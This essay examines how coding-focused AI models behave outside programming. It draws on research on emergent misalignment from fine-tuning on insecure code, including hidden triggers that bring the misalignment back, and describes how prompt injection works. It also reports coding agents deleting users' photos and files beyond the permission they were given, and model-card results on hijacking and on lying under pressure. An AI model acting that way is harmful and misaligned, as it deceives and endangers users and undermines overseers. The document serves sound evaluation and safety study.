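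*I Am Code* (2023), a book of poems by code-davinci-002, shows how convincing such a character can be. According to Kirkus Reviews, the project began at a wedding in 2022, when the groom, computer scientist Dan Selsam, showed editors Brent Katz, Simon Rich and Josh Morgenthau a poem in the style of Philip Larkin that his computer had produced in less than a second. The editors later asked the model to write as itself, and many of the poems were bleak. In one about humans, the speaker says repeatedly that its creator is dead, then calls for help.

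Much of this character came from the request. When a prompt introduces a poem by an AI about its feelings towards humans, the model is likely to continue with whatever usually follows such an introduction, and people have written many stories about lonely or vengeful machines. The same model had imitated Philip Larkin just as readily, and nobody took those poems as descriptions of the model itself.

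The editors then steered the model further by telling it which of its poems they liked best and asking for more like them, so each batch of dark poems made the next batch darker. They admit that the book might have been different if they had favored the cheerful poems.

The editors were also very selective. They estimated that about 90% of the model's output was boring, repetitive or plagiarised, but the model could produce sixty poems a minute. At that rate, it would write 3,600 poems in an hour, of which 360 might be worth reading. If only a quarter of those were bleak, the editors would have 90 bleak poems, enough for a short book, even though most of the model's better poems would not be bleak.

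Some lines that read as anguish may have a technical cause. Base models easily fall into loops, because once a line has appeared several times, the most likely continuation is the same line again. Hachette Book Group's *code-davinci-002* gives the editors' usual settings as a temperature of 0.7 and a maximum length of 256 tokens. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when it picks one:

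*p*_new(token) ∝ *p*(token)^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, if two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, these become about 64% and 36%. Lower temperatures therefore make it a little harder for the model to escape a loop.

One of the editors' observations suggests the opposite. Without giving any sample poems, they asked for a cheerful, upbeat poem by code-davinci-002 about humans, but the speaker was a god threatening to destroy the world and rebuild it. The model evidently produced a menacing voice readily when the prompt named it as the poet. But this is a single poem, and it too ended in a loop.

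A fair test would change only the poet's name in the prompt and record the mood of every poem, including the discarded ones. It would also include a general base model. The editors didn't do this, and hardly anyone can now, because OpenAI restricted access to code-davinci-002 in March 2023.

The book is good evidence that a model offered for programming could write striking verse in a consistent voice, but not that the model had feelings about its makers or that training on code had made it gloomy. One of the editors guessed that OpenAI hadn't bothered to make a model meant for code more polite. That is plausible, since code-davinci-002 was a base model, unlike OpenAI's chat models. Anyone who offers a base code model to staff for general use has to define its character in the prompt, or it will take on whatever character the staff's own wording suggests.

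### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning can also change a model's existing character. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Because the training data was deliberately bad, this isn't evidence that ordinary coding assistants give such answers, but it does show that training on code can affect a model's behavior well beyond coding.

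The finding was an accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers had been studying how well models can describe their own habits. They collected 6,000 examples, each pairing a request (such as one for a function that copies a file) with a program containing a security flaw. The data did not label the programs as unsafe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on these examples and asked them to rate themselves. GPT-4o rated its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched human values.

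The researchers asked the model other questions because of that low score. Some of its answers praised the Nazis or proposed that AIs should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested poisoning him. It still refused to explain how to make napalm, so it hadn't simply lost its ability to refuse.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards, because the answers were interesting, but had fixed the 48 beforehand. The lower figure, about one harmful answer in 17, is therefore the fairer estimate.

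Betley and colleagues used several comparisons to narrow down the cause:

- They fine-tuned models on secure code. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so neither fine-tuning nor code was enough to cause the effect.
- They kept the insecure programs but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a lesson. These models seemed fine too, so the flawed programs were not enough either.
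- They compared the models with jailbroken ones, which had learned from fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests. On innocent questions, such as what the model would wish for, the models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers much more often.

Smaller models were less affected. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code.

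Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that Betley and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model for programming. Giordani compared three versions of the Qwen model: the base model, the instruction-tuned one, and the one fine-tuned on insecure code. He took a harmful answer from the original study, expressing a wish to kill people dangerous to the model, and calculated the probability each version assigned to each word.

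The instruction-tuned version gave the answer a low probability, which dropped further as the text became more unethical. The base model and the insecure version gave it much higher probabilities, which were very similar to each other. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model favoured "help" and "provide", while the other two spread their probability over more words, including "control" and "erase".

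Giordani concludes that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the effects of instruction tuning, so the base model's behavior returns. On this view, the fine-tuned assistant resembles the poet of *I Am Code*, because neither has a stable assistant character that makes darker continuations unlikely. But the probabilities a model assigns to chosen sentences don't show how often a user would get a harmful answer.

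### Why bad code might bring out a bad character

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, and instruction tuning then brings out one of them, a helpful assistant. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises the argument that an assistant that puts security flaws into its code may be generally malicious or sarcastic, or may want to harm the user. Training on such code therefore makes such characters more likely on every subject.

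An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a helpful assistant hides a flaw in one program out of 100, a malicious one hides a flaw in 50, and the malicious character starts with a probability of 0.1%. The malicious character is 50 times as likely to hide a flaw, so each flawed program multiplies its odds by 50. Its probability rises to about 5% after one flawed program and about 71% after two. If the user asks for insecure code for a lesson, both characters would supply it, so the odds hardly change. This reasoning explains why the same programs had different effects when the requests changed, although fine-tuning doesn't literally perform the calculation.

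OpenAI's researchers looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks up a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They proceeded in steps:

1. They ran 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad code or bad advice.
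2. They ranked the features by how much more active each had become.
3. They artificially strengthened each of the top features in the original model, to see whether it caused harmful answers, and weakened it in the fine-tuned models, to see whether the harmful answers stopped.
4. They read the training documents that activated the important features most strongly.

Strengthening the feature with the largest effect made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that the feature contributes to the behaviour. The researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature because it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining data. In a related experiment, they rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code, and the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad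 boy" persona in its written reasoning.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made a previously well-behaved model give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for the origins of these features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination. If the paper is right, some of a misaligned model's hostility comes from human fiction, as code-davinci-002's despair may have.

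Changing character is probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that restoring certain ones makes the model behave well again. This fits Giordani's view that earlier training wears away. Wang and colleagues found evidence against that view, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. But that version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have worn that training away.

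Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play different characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values, on a scale from 0 to 5, as each of 100 invented people. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. It also contradicted itself more often when asked the same question again in the same role. A model in this state would be a poor choice for role-play or writing dialogue, even if it never suggested anything harmful.

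### How far the finding extends

Costa and Vicente also repeated the original comparison in four model families. A grader, itself a language model, scored the answers to Betley's eight selected questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
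| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the scores of all four models. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, though much less. A company that fine-tunes its own model on secure code should therefore still check how it answers questions outside programming.

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less reliable. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each, and had them complete 240 neutral sentences. Completing a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, one model described ending the friendship when trained on secure code and a killing when trained on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models differed significantly between their secure and insecure versions in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The earlier result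 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion, doesn't fit that pattern well.

In the seven runs with a significant effect, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the skill they were being trained in before their other answers got worse. That skill, writing insecure code, is undesirable, but the timing suggests that stopping early could protect a model during more useful training. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call the effect avoidable.

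It is less clear whether anyone can reliably repair an affected model. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment by fine-tuning on about 200 good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that such repairs can hide the problem. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations during training, then asked the usual questions either plainly or with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding data.

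When 20% of the training mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time under the coding-style instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. Further training on 10,000 good conversations didn't remove the effect. At least for GPT-4.1, models trained on insecure code "for educational purposes" also misbehaved when the question contained similar cues, although such models had seemed harmless in the original study.

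People usually ask a coding assistant for personal advice from inside a programming tool. The standing instructions, file names and formatting around the question may resemble the training data more than a plain chat window does. It is therefore safer for evaluators to test non-programming questions in the actual product than to send them to the model alone.

A few experiments come closer to how developers train coding models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on flawed human-written data, and the models became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. In the same work, models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks to earn a reward showed no broad misalignment, but they did deceive and sabotage oversight more. An evaluator should therefore ask who has fine-tuned a coding assistant and on what data, particularly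 if the organisation has trained it on its own unreviewed code.

### A coding agent on someone's own files

A harmful answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, but a coding agent can act by itself. Since late 2025, many more people without programming experience have been letting coding agents do this.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes in *How shifting risk to users makes Claude Code more powerful* (2026) how word spread over the holidays that Claude Code was useful for more than code. The writer Matt Yglesias, who isn't a programmer, put the data from a large American social survey into a folder and asked questions about it, and Claude Code wrote the statistical programs to answer them. Anthropic then launched Cowork for people like him.

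Lee argues that Claude Code differs from a web chatbot mainly in having "a different philosophy about risk and responsibility", rather than in any particular feature. A chatbot usually works on copies that the user uploads, so if it ruins a spreadsheet, the original is safe. An agent works on the original files, so it can tidy a thousand of them without any uploading, but it can also lose them.

Programmers are fairly well placed to take on this risk. They usually keep their projects under version control, which stores earlier versions of every file, often with a copy on another computer. They can also read the commands the agent proposes. An office worker who gives the same agent a folder of invoices takes on the same risk, often without either protection.

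In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise the desktop of his wife's computer. According to dev.ua, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder of family photographs, apparently while trying to rename it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, says the folder held about 15 years of photos and other mementos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number at more than 15,000 photos and says the agent used a terminal command, which bypassed the Trash. Apple support eventually helped Davidov restore the files from iCloud.

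All these reports rest on Davidov's own posts, so they amount to one account, which the database lists as an allegation. Still, the sequence of events is specific and technically ordinary. His permission covered temporary files, but the command affected something else. A programmer might have caught the mistake by reading the command, but Davidov had only the agent's description of it.

A less well-documented case from around June 2, 2026 ended worse. In *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D*, a post on the support forum for the code editor Cursor, a user reported asking Cursor's agent to clean up a Windows desktop stored on a second drive. The agent deleted every personal file and folder, leaving only a few development folders. Recovery software restored files of the right size, but they contained only zeros. Nobody appears to have confirmed this account independently. The development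 folders suggest that the user was a programmer and that programming experience isn't complete protection.

### What the safeguards cover

OpenAI had described this kind of accident before either incident. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on a coding model released that November, warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations. Codex's two main safeguards against them were a sandbox around the agent and special training for the model.

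The sandbox depends on where the agent runs. In the cloud, OpenAI gives the agent an isolated container, in effect a separate computer that can't reach the user's own. On Mac or Linux, the operating system restricts the agent's commands. By default, the agent has no network access and can edit files only in the current workspace, the folder the user has opened. If a command fails because of these limits, the user can let the agent rerun it with full access.

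This suits programming, where the workspace is typically one project and most of what the user values is outside it or backed up. If somebody opens the desktop or a folder of family photos as the workspace, the files that most need protection are inside the boundary, where the agent is allowed to change them. A sandbox working as designed would not prevent a loss like Davidov's.

The training addressed a narrower problem OpenAI had noticed, which was that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's changes. So during training, OpenAI added a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits to the files, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also built a test of whether the model preserves a user's changes.

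The same problem arises in office work, for example when a colleague corrects a shared spreadsheet while an agent is updating it. The training may well help there too, but OpenAI developed it for programming. Leaving someone's edits in place is a different skill from recognising that an unlabelled folder contains the only copies of someone's photographs.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file. The attack can work because a model receives the user's request and the document's contents as one long text, so a sentence in the document can influence it in the same way as an instruction from the user. OpenAI lists leaked data, harmful changes to code and deleted files among the possible results. It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to ignore injected instructions in the coding environment, and tested it with attempts to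 make it abandon its task or carry out a specific action later.

Office work exposes an agent to more text from strangers than programming does, because the agent has to read job applications, invoices and customers' emails to do its task. The agent often also needs network access to reach a mailbox or a calendar, so the user has to turn on access that is off by default for safety. An agent with access to private files, text from strangers and a way to send data out has everything needed for a leak. Good results against attacks in a coding environment are somewhat reassuring, but they don't measure how well the agent resists attacks hidden in documents such as CVs.

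Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, a guide for the university's staff and students, sensibly treats the risk as dependent on what the agent can see and is allowed to do. It notes that Claude can delete files in any folder a user connects, and advises keeping financial records, passwords and personal data out of those folders. The advice is easy to follow when sorting lecture notes but much harder when preparing expense claims, because the agent needs the financial records to do the job.

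Asking for approval before each risky command helps only if the user can judge the command. Even very rare mistakes add up in a large organisation. Suppose 200 office workers each approve 20 commands a week for 50 weeks, or 200,000 a year, and one command in 100,000 would destroy something in a way they can't recognise. The organisation should then expect about two such accidents a year. An evaluator would need about 300,000 test commands without an accident to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. Giving the agent a copy of the folder takes far less work than such testing, and means that a mistake destroys nothing.

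### Poor fit without danger

An agent can also be unsuitable for a task without endangering anyone, partly because office workers may not specify their requests the way programmers do. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) assessed what Codex could do for a user who was used to defining software requirements. It warned that ambiguity was more likely from people without that experience. Its risk analysis did consider inexperienced users.

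A programmer who asks an agent for a list of customers without duplicates may think to say whether two people at the same address count as one, but an office worker may not realise that there is a choice to make. The agent will usually choose anyway, and the list it produces won't show which choice it made.

Research is particularly likely to suffer from this. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on work such as proposing changes to a program, reviewing code and building web pages, most of which ends in something a colleague can use or check. A researcher often also needs to know how the agent reached its result. In a survey like the one Yglesias used, the answer can depend on how the program treats people who skipped a question, and a clean chart with a one-sentence conclusion doesn't show that decision. Training on finished products probably makes agents too quick to deliver one, but this is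 an inference from the kind of training, and confirming it would require a comparison on real research tasks. Yglesias could ask Claude Code to list its assumptions and try the alternatives, but he would need to know enough statistics to realize that he should.

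## Choosing what to test when use and purpose differ

Nobody has time to run every test that the model behind a coding assistant might need. Checking a statistical analysis, for example, calls for quite different tests from protecting a folder of photographs or judging a reply to someone in distress. An evaluator has to choose whether to test what the developer made the product for, what people are likely to do with it, or everything the model can do.

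### Intended use, likely use or everything

The intended use is the easiest to test because the evaluator knows who the users are and what they will ask for, and can often run the code to see whether it works. It also seems fair to judge a product by what its developer claims for it, but the developer writes that claim and can leave itself less to test by calling a general model a coding model, without changing the model.

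Testing a model on its likely uses focuses effort on the failures people will meet. If office staff send a fifth of the requests, testing only programming leaves those requests unexamined. Before release, though, there are no requests to count, so the evaluator has to guess from an earlier version or a similar product. Usage counts also give almost no weight to something that comes up once in 10,000 sessions, even if a mistake there could kill someone.

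The case for testing everything is strongest for dangerous abilities. Someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore what the model was designed for, and one such person may be enough to cause serious harm. The tests also often exist already, because the developer has run them on another model. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's coding models, calls the usual tests for harmful chat "a bit out of place" for such a model but still worth running, since they could reveal a substantial drop in scores.

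A long list of tests takes time to run and is likely to raise false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. If each of 50 independent tests has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%.

A test that leaves out the harness and the setting in which people use the model can also mislead, making the model look better or worse than it is in use. The proofreading test with a Python interpreter showed that the same model can do much better or worse depending on what the harness supplies. A plain chat test would have missed most of the harm in the models trained partly on insecure code. In other cases, a chat test overstates the harm because the product's standing instructions or filters would have stopped the bad answer.

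To test reliability, it seems best to start with how the model is likely to be used in the real product, and to cover at least the developer's stated purpose. Tests of the bare model are better for finding out whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Two developers' system cards show how hard it is to keep these two aims separate.

### The card for Grok Code Fast 1

In August 2025, xAI released a fast, cheap model for coding agents. The company trained it first on a data mix weighted toward code, then on demonstrations of coding and tool use in several harnesses. Customers could use the model through other companies' products or directly through xAI's API.

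xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes the model as intended for coding but acknowledges that people can also use it as a general chat model, inside a harness or through the API. xAI therefore repeated the safety tests it had run on Grok 4, its general model, except those for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy.

The card doesn't explain the omissions. Omitting political bias is perhaps the easiest to defend, since few people ask a coding agent about elections, although xAI's reason for running the other chat tests applies to it just as well. Omitting sycophancy is harder to defend. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published a year later, defines it as the tendency to give up a correct answer and agree with a user who confidently states a wrong one. Programmers often state wrong answers confidently. If one insists that a fault is in the database when it is elsewhere,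 a sycophantic agent may rewrite the database code and leave the fault unfixed.

These are the main results for behaviour, as opposed to dangerous knowledge:

| Test | What it measures | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Answers to requests for help with serious crimes | Conversation | 0% |
| AgentHarm | Compliance with harmful tasks that need tools | Agent with tools | 17.0% |
| AgentDojo | Attempts to hijack the agent that succeed | Agent with tools | 26.9% |
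| MASK | Lies under pressure | API, no harness | 71.9% |

In chat, the model refused every direct request for help with a serious crime, even when testers tried to trick it, but it complied with 17% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm. The two tests used different tasks as well as different settings, so access to tools may not fully explain the gap. Still, anyone who had seen only the chat result would have overestimated how reliably the agent refuses harmful tasks.

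The AgentDojo result probably matters most for the model's stated purpose. In that test, an attacker tries to divert an agent from its task, for example by getting it to send out private data. The attacks succeeded more than a quarter of the time, yet xAI describes the model as robust to them with its safeguards in place.

xAI also chose different settings for different tests. It measured dangerous abilities inside a harness, with the safeguards removed, because it expected tools such as search to make the model more capable. It measured honesty through the API without a harness, as it had for Grok 4. Using the same method makes the two models comparable, and some customers do call the API directly. But the card has no measurement of honesty in the setting for which xAI built the model.

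Microsoft, which offers the model to customers of its Azure cloud service, ran its own tests. According to Microsoft's *grok-code-fast-1*, the model was less safe than the others it had tested and offered in the same range. It was more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content, and attempts to get round its safeguards succeeded significantly more often. These results are hard to reconcile with xAI's 0% for refusals under attack, though the two companies used different tests and perhaps different safety instructions. Microsoft tells customers to run their own evaluations for their intended uses. This is sound advice because xAI tested the model mostly as it had tested Grok 4, and Microsoft tested it for its cloud service, which leaves the customer to test it for the job.

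### What MASK measures

MASK is a set of about 1,500 questions that tests whether a model will say something it "believes" to be false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie, so they don't have to decide whether a model really believes anything.

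One of their examples concerns the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers put the model under pressure to get the fact wrong. For the poverty rate, they might ask for a press statement on behalf of an official who needs the figure to look low.
2. They ask the model for the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the fact is a matter of yes or no, they add two indirect questions.
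3. Another language model reads the replies and notes which answer, if any, each one commits to.
4. A program compares the answers. If the model consistently gave 11.4% when asked neutrally but wrote 5% in the press statement, the program counts a lie.

If a model's best estimate of a rate is 9% and it writes 9%, its answer is honest even if the estimate is wrong. The difference between accuracy and honesty matters because many tests of "truthfulness" give higher scores to models with more knowledge. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to lie more.

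The score is the share of all questions on which the model lies:

lie rate = answers that contradict the model's belief / all questions

Evasive answers stay in the total but don't count as lies. Answers to questions on which the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies either. A model that dodged every question would score 0%, so a score of 71.9% doesn't mean the other 28.1% of answers were honest, since some may have been evasive. The test also doesn't cover misleading someone by leaving things out.

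In the paper's table of ten models, scores range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, an older xAI model. Grok Code Fast 1 scored higher than all ten, but xAI ran that test itself, and the details may differ from the paper's.

MASK's questions have little to do with writing programs. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the six kinds of pressure include asking a model to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and stand by something false it said earlier. Continuing a draft is ordinary office work, and many people who write press statements are familiar with the pressure to improve a figure. MASK is therefore more informative about unintended uses of a coding model than about its intended one.

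This is somewhat relevant to programming too. A coding agent tells its user whether the tests passed, what it changed and what it left out. If the user has made it clear that the work must be finished by tonight, the agent is under similar pressure. It is an open question whether a model that gives in to one kind of pressure also gives in to the other. Researchers could test this by planting failing tests in a project and reading the agent's reports.

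### A limit of one in two

On August 20, 2025, six days before the date on Grok Code Fast 1's model card, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* set a condition for deploying a system: its dishonesty rate must be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Grok Code Fast 1's rate was well over that, and xAI released it anyway. The framework makes no exception for coding models, and xAI didn't mention the condition in the model card.

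The gap is too large to be explained by sampling or grading errors. If xAI used the 1,000 public questions, chance could shift the result by about three percentage points either way. Ren and colleagues checked their automatic grading on 150 examples and found that it agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. Even if xAI's grading were no better and every error had counted an honest answer as a lie, the corrected rate of lying would still be about 58%.

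xAI gave a reason for discounting the result, which was that the model was for coding and it didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. It also thought that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer anything that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. A request to put a false figure in a press statement usually shows no such intent.

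The first of these arguments is partly right. A model that lies in press statements does little damage if nobody asks it to write them. But xAI ran the test because people could use the model for general chat, then set the result aside on the grounds that few people would. By that reasoning, no score could have affected the release, however bad. If a company thinks a result matters only above a certain level of use, it can write that level into the limit beforehand and then measure use.

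The limit may have been a poor one. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophically misaligned model. If so, Grok Code Fast 1's score is weak evidence of whether it was dangerous in that way, whichever side of the limit it fell on. The episode is better evidence about xAI, which set a rule for deployment and within days released a model that broke it. xAI had also conceded in the framework that a model may behave differently when it can recognise a test, and a role-playing prompt is fairly easy to recognise.

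xAI kept the limit in the next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), at the end of December. It had changed the test by April 2026, when it reported using a modified MASK in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). In the current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, the MASK limit is gone.

In August 2026, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 1.90% for Grok 4.6. It used a corrected grading that doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and shows that it knows this. The correction is reasonable for testing whether a model deceives the person it is talking to. By that standard, the older model's 71.9% would be too high, but by an unknown amount, because xAI hasn't published a regraded score for it. The correction is less useful to an evaluator worried about press statements, because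 the public reads a false figure in a statement without seeing the role-play.

The division between models used for coding and those used for other work can change quickly. Grok 4.6, for example, is the default model in both xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, and its add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel. xAI tested it for sycophancy this time, and treats its results on typical consumer chat prompts as applying to Grok Build too.

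### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in conversation

OpenAI faced a similar choice in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the coding model discussed earlier. It ran its usual tests for harmful conversation and published the scores, but wrote in the system card that it didn't consider these tests a reflection of real-world risk for a model focused on coding. It added that the model was not intended for general-purpose chat applications and that OpenAI would not deploy it in one.

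The tests use difficult conversations modelled on real ones, and the score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's rules. The comparison model is GPT-5.1-thinking, a general one. These are some of the 13 categories:

| Category | GPT-5.1-thinking | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Help with illicit acts | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Harassment | 74.7% | 82.9% |
| Self-harm | 94.7% | 97.5% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 78.5% | 91.7% |
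| Mental health | 68.4% | 51.9% |
| Plain average of all 13 | 88.2% | 91.3% |

OpenAI summarizes the results by saying that the coding model "generally performs on par with or higher than" the general one. The coding model scored higher in ten categories and the same in two, but in the mental health category it broke the rules in 48.1% of replies, against 31.6% for the general model. Its average score was still higher, so a reader who looked only at the average would have missed the one category where it did worse.

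OpenAI chose these conversations because its models had trouble with them, so the failure rates in ordinary use are presumably much lower. It is also impossible to say how much of the difference is due to chance without the number of conversations in each category. But this kind of off-label use can happen in any product with a text box. A programmer who has been up all night with a failing project may tell the coding agent how he feels because that is the window he has open. Such messages are probably very rare, but a bad reply could have very serious consequences.

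On the whole, OpenAI handled the mismatch better than xAI did, because it made a promise about where it would deploy the model, which it could keep and outsiders could check. xAI instead predicted what its users would do, which it couldn't control. OpenAI's promise covers only its own deployments in general chat applications, so it doesn't prevent someone from asking a general question inside Codex.

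OpenAI's wording has changed slightly over time. In the *GPT-5-Codex System Card* (September 2025), OpenAI said that it neither intended nor expected people to use the model for general-purpose chat, but that conversations about a user's own code were part of its purpose. It repeated the November wording and the promise in *GPT-5.2-Codex* in December. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), it again doubted that the conversational tests reflected real-world risk, and cited the November card's statement that the model was "not intended for conversational use". The comparison was slightly less favourable this time, with OpenAI describing the new model as on a par with or close to GPT-5.2-Thinking, whereas the November model had been on a par or higher.

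OpenAI's usage figures showed that around a million knowledge workers were using Codex each week by June 2026. The figures describe the product rather than any one model, and OpenAI had released at least two newer Codex models since the November card, so they don't show that OpenAI was wrong about how people would use the model in that card. Writing a memo or cleaning up a spreadsheet in Codex is also different from general chat, so the growth in office work doesn't break OpenAI's promise.

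The growth does expose a gap between the two kinds of test in these cards. Tests of conversation show whether a model says something harmful, and tests of coding show whether its programs work, but neither shows whether an expense claim is right. By February, OpenAI was advertising GPT-5.3-Codex as combining coding with "professional knowledge" and as suited to long tasks involving research, so some office work is arguably part of that model's purpose. Evaluating how well it does such work will require tests that begin with a folder of documents and end with a finished file.

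Even within the intended use, the results were less reassuring than the conversational ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored only 0.75 on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex.

### Purpose in model cards and in EU law

The practice of publishing such cards goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019). They proposed that every released model come with a short document, including a section on intended use that lists the main uses, the main users and the uses that are out of scope. They based the out-of-scope list on warning labels for food and toys. They proposed that developers name the situations in which somebody might easily use the model by mistake, and point to a better model if there is one. For example, a developer might warn that a text classifier doesn't work on very short texts.

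They also wanted developers to test foreseeable and difficult cases as well as typical ones, and to report results separately for different groups of people and conditions. By this standard, OpenAI's card clearly lists general chat as out of scope but doesn't cover office work. In its card for Grok Code Fast 1, xAI mentions the other use people might make of the model but doesn't say whether it is in scope. xAI is more explicit in its card for Grok 4.6, which excludes autonomous high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, law and finance unless people oversee them and experts check the results.

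Mitchell and colleagues made a recommendation, whereas the European Union's AI Act turns similar ideas into duties, mainly for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 9, the provider of such a system must assess its risks both when it is used for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines broadly. Most coding assistants aren't high-risk, so this duty doesn't bind their makers, but it is still sensible for any evaluator to consider both kinds of use. A developer that writes in its model card that people can use a coding model for general chat would struggle to claim that it didn't foresee that use.

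Under Article 25, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose, as in the CV-screening example, takes on the provider's duties, including the risk assessment. The original supplier normally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A line about out-of-scope uses can therefore affect which company has to do the testing and how much help it gets.

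These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has delayed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that have their own safety rules, such as toys. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. These include documenting a model's intended tasks and the kinds of system other companies can build it into.

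### How a change in use raises the failure rate

Reporting results separately matters because a product can become less reliable while the model stays exactly the same. Suppose a coding assistant fails in 0.1% of programming sessions and in 5% of all others. If *s* is the share of off-label sessions, the overall failure rate is

(1 − *s*) × 0.1% + *s* × 5%

If 1% of sessions are off-label, the total is 0.099% + 0.05% = 0.149%. If 20% are, the total is 0.08% + 1% = 1.08%, about seven times as much.

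| Off-label share | Overall failure rate | Failures per million sessions | Share of failures that are off-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.149% | 1,490 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.198% | 1,980 | 51% |
| 5% | 0.345% | 3,450 | 72% |
| 20% | 1.080% | 10,800 | 93% |

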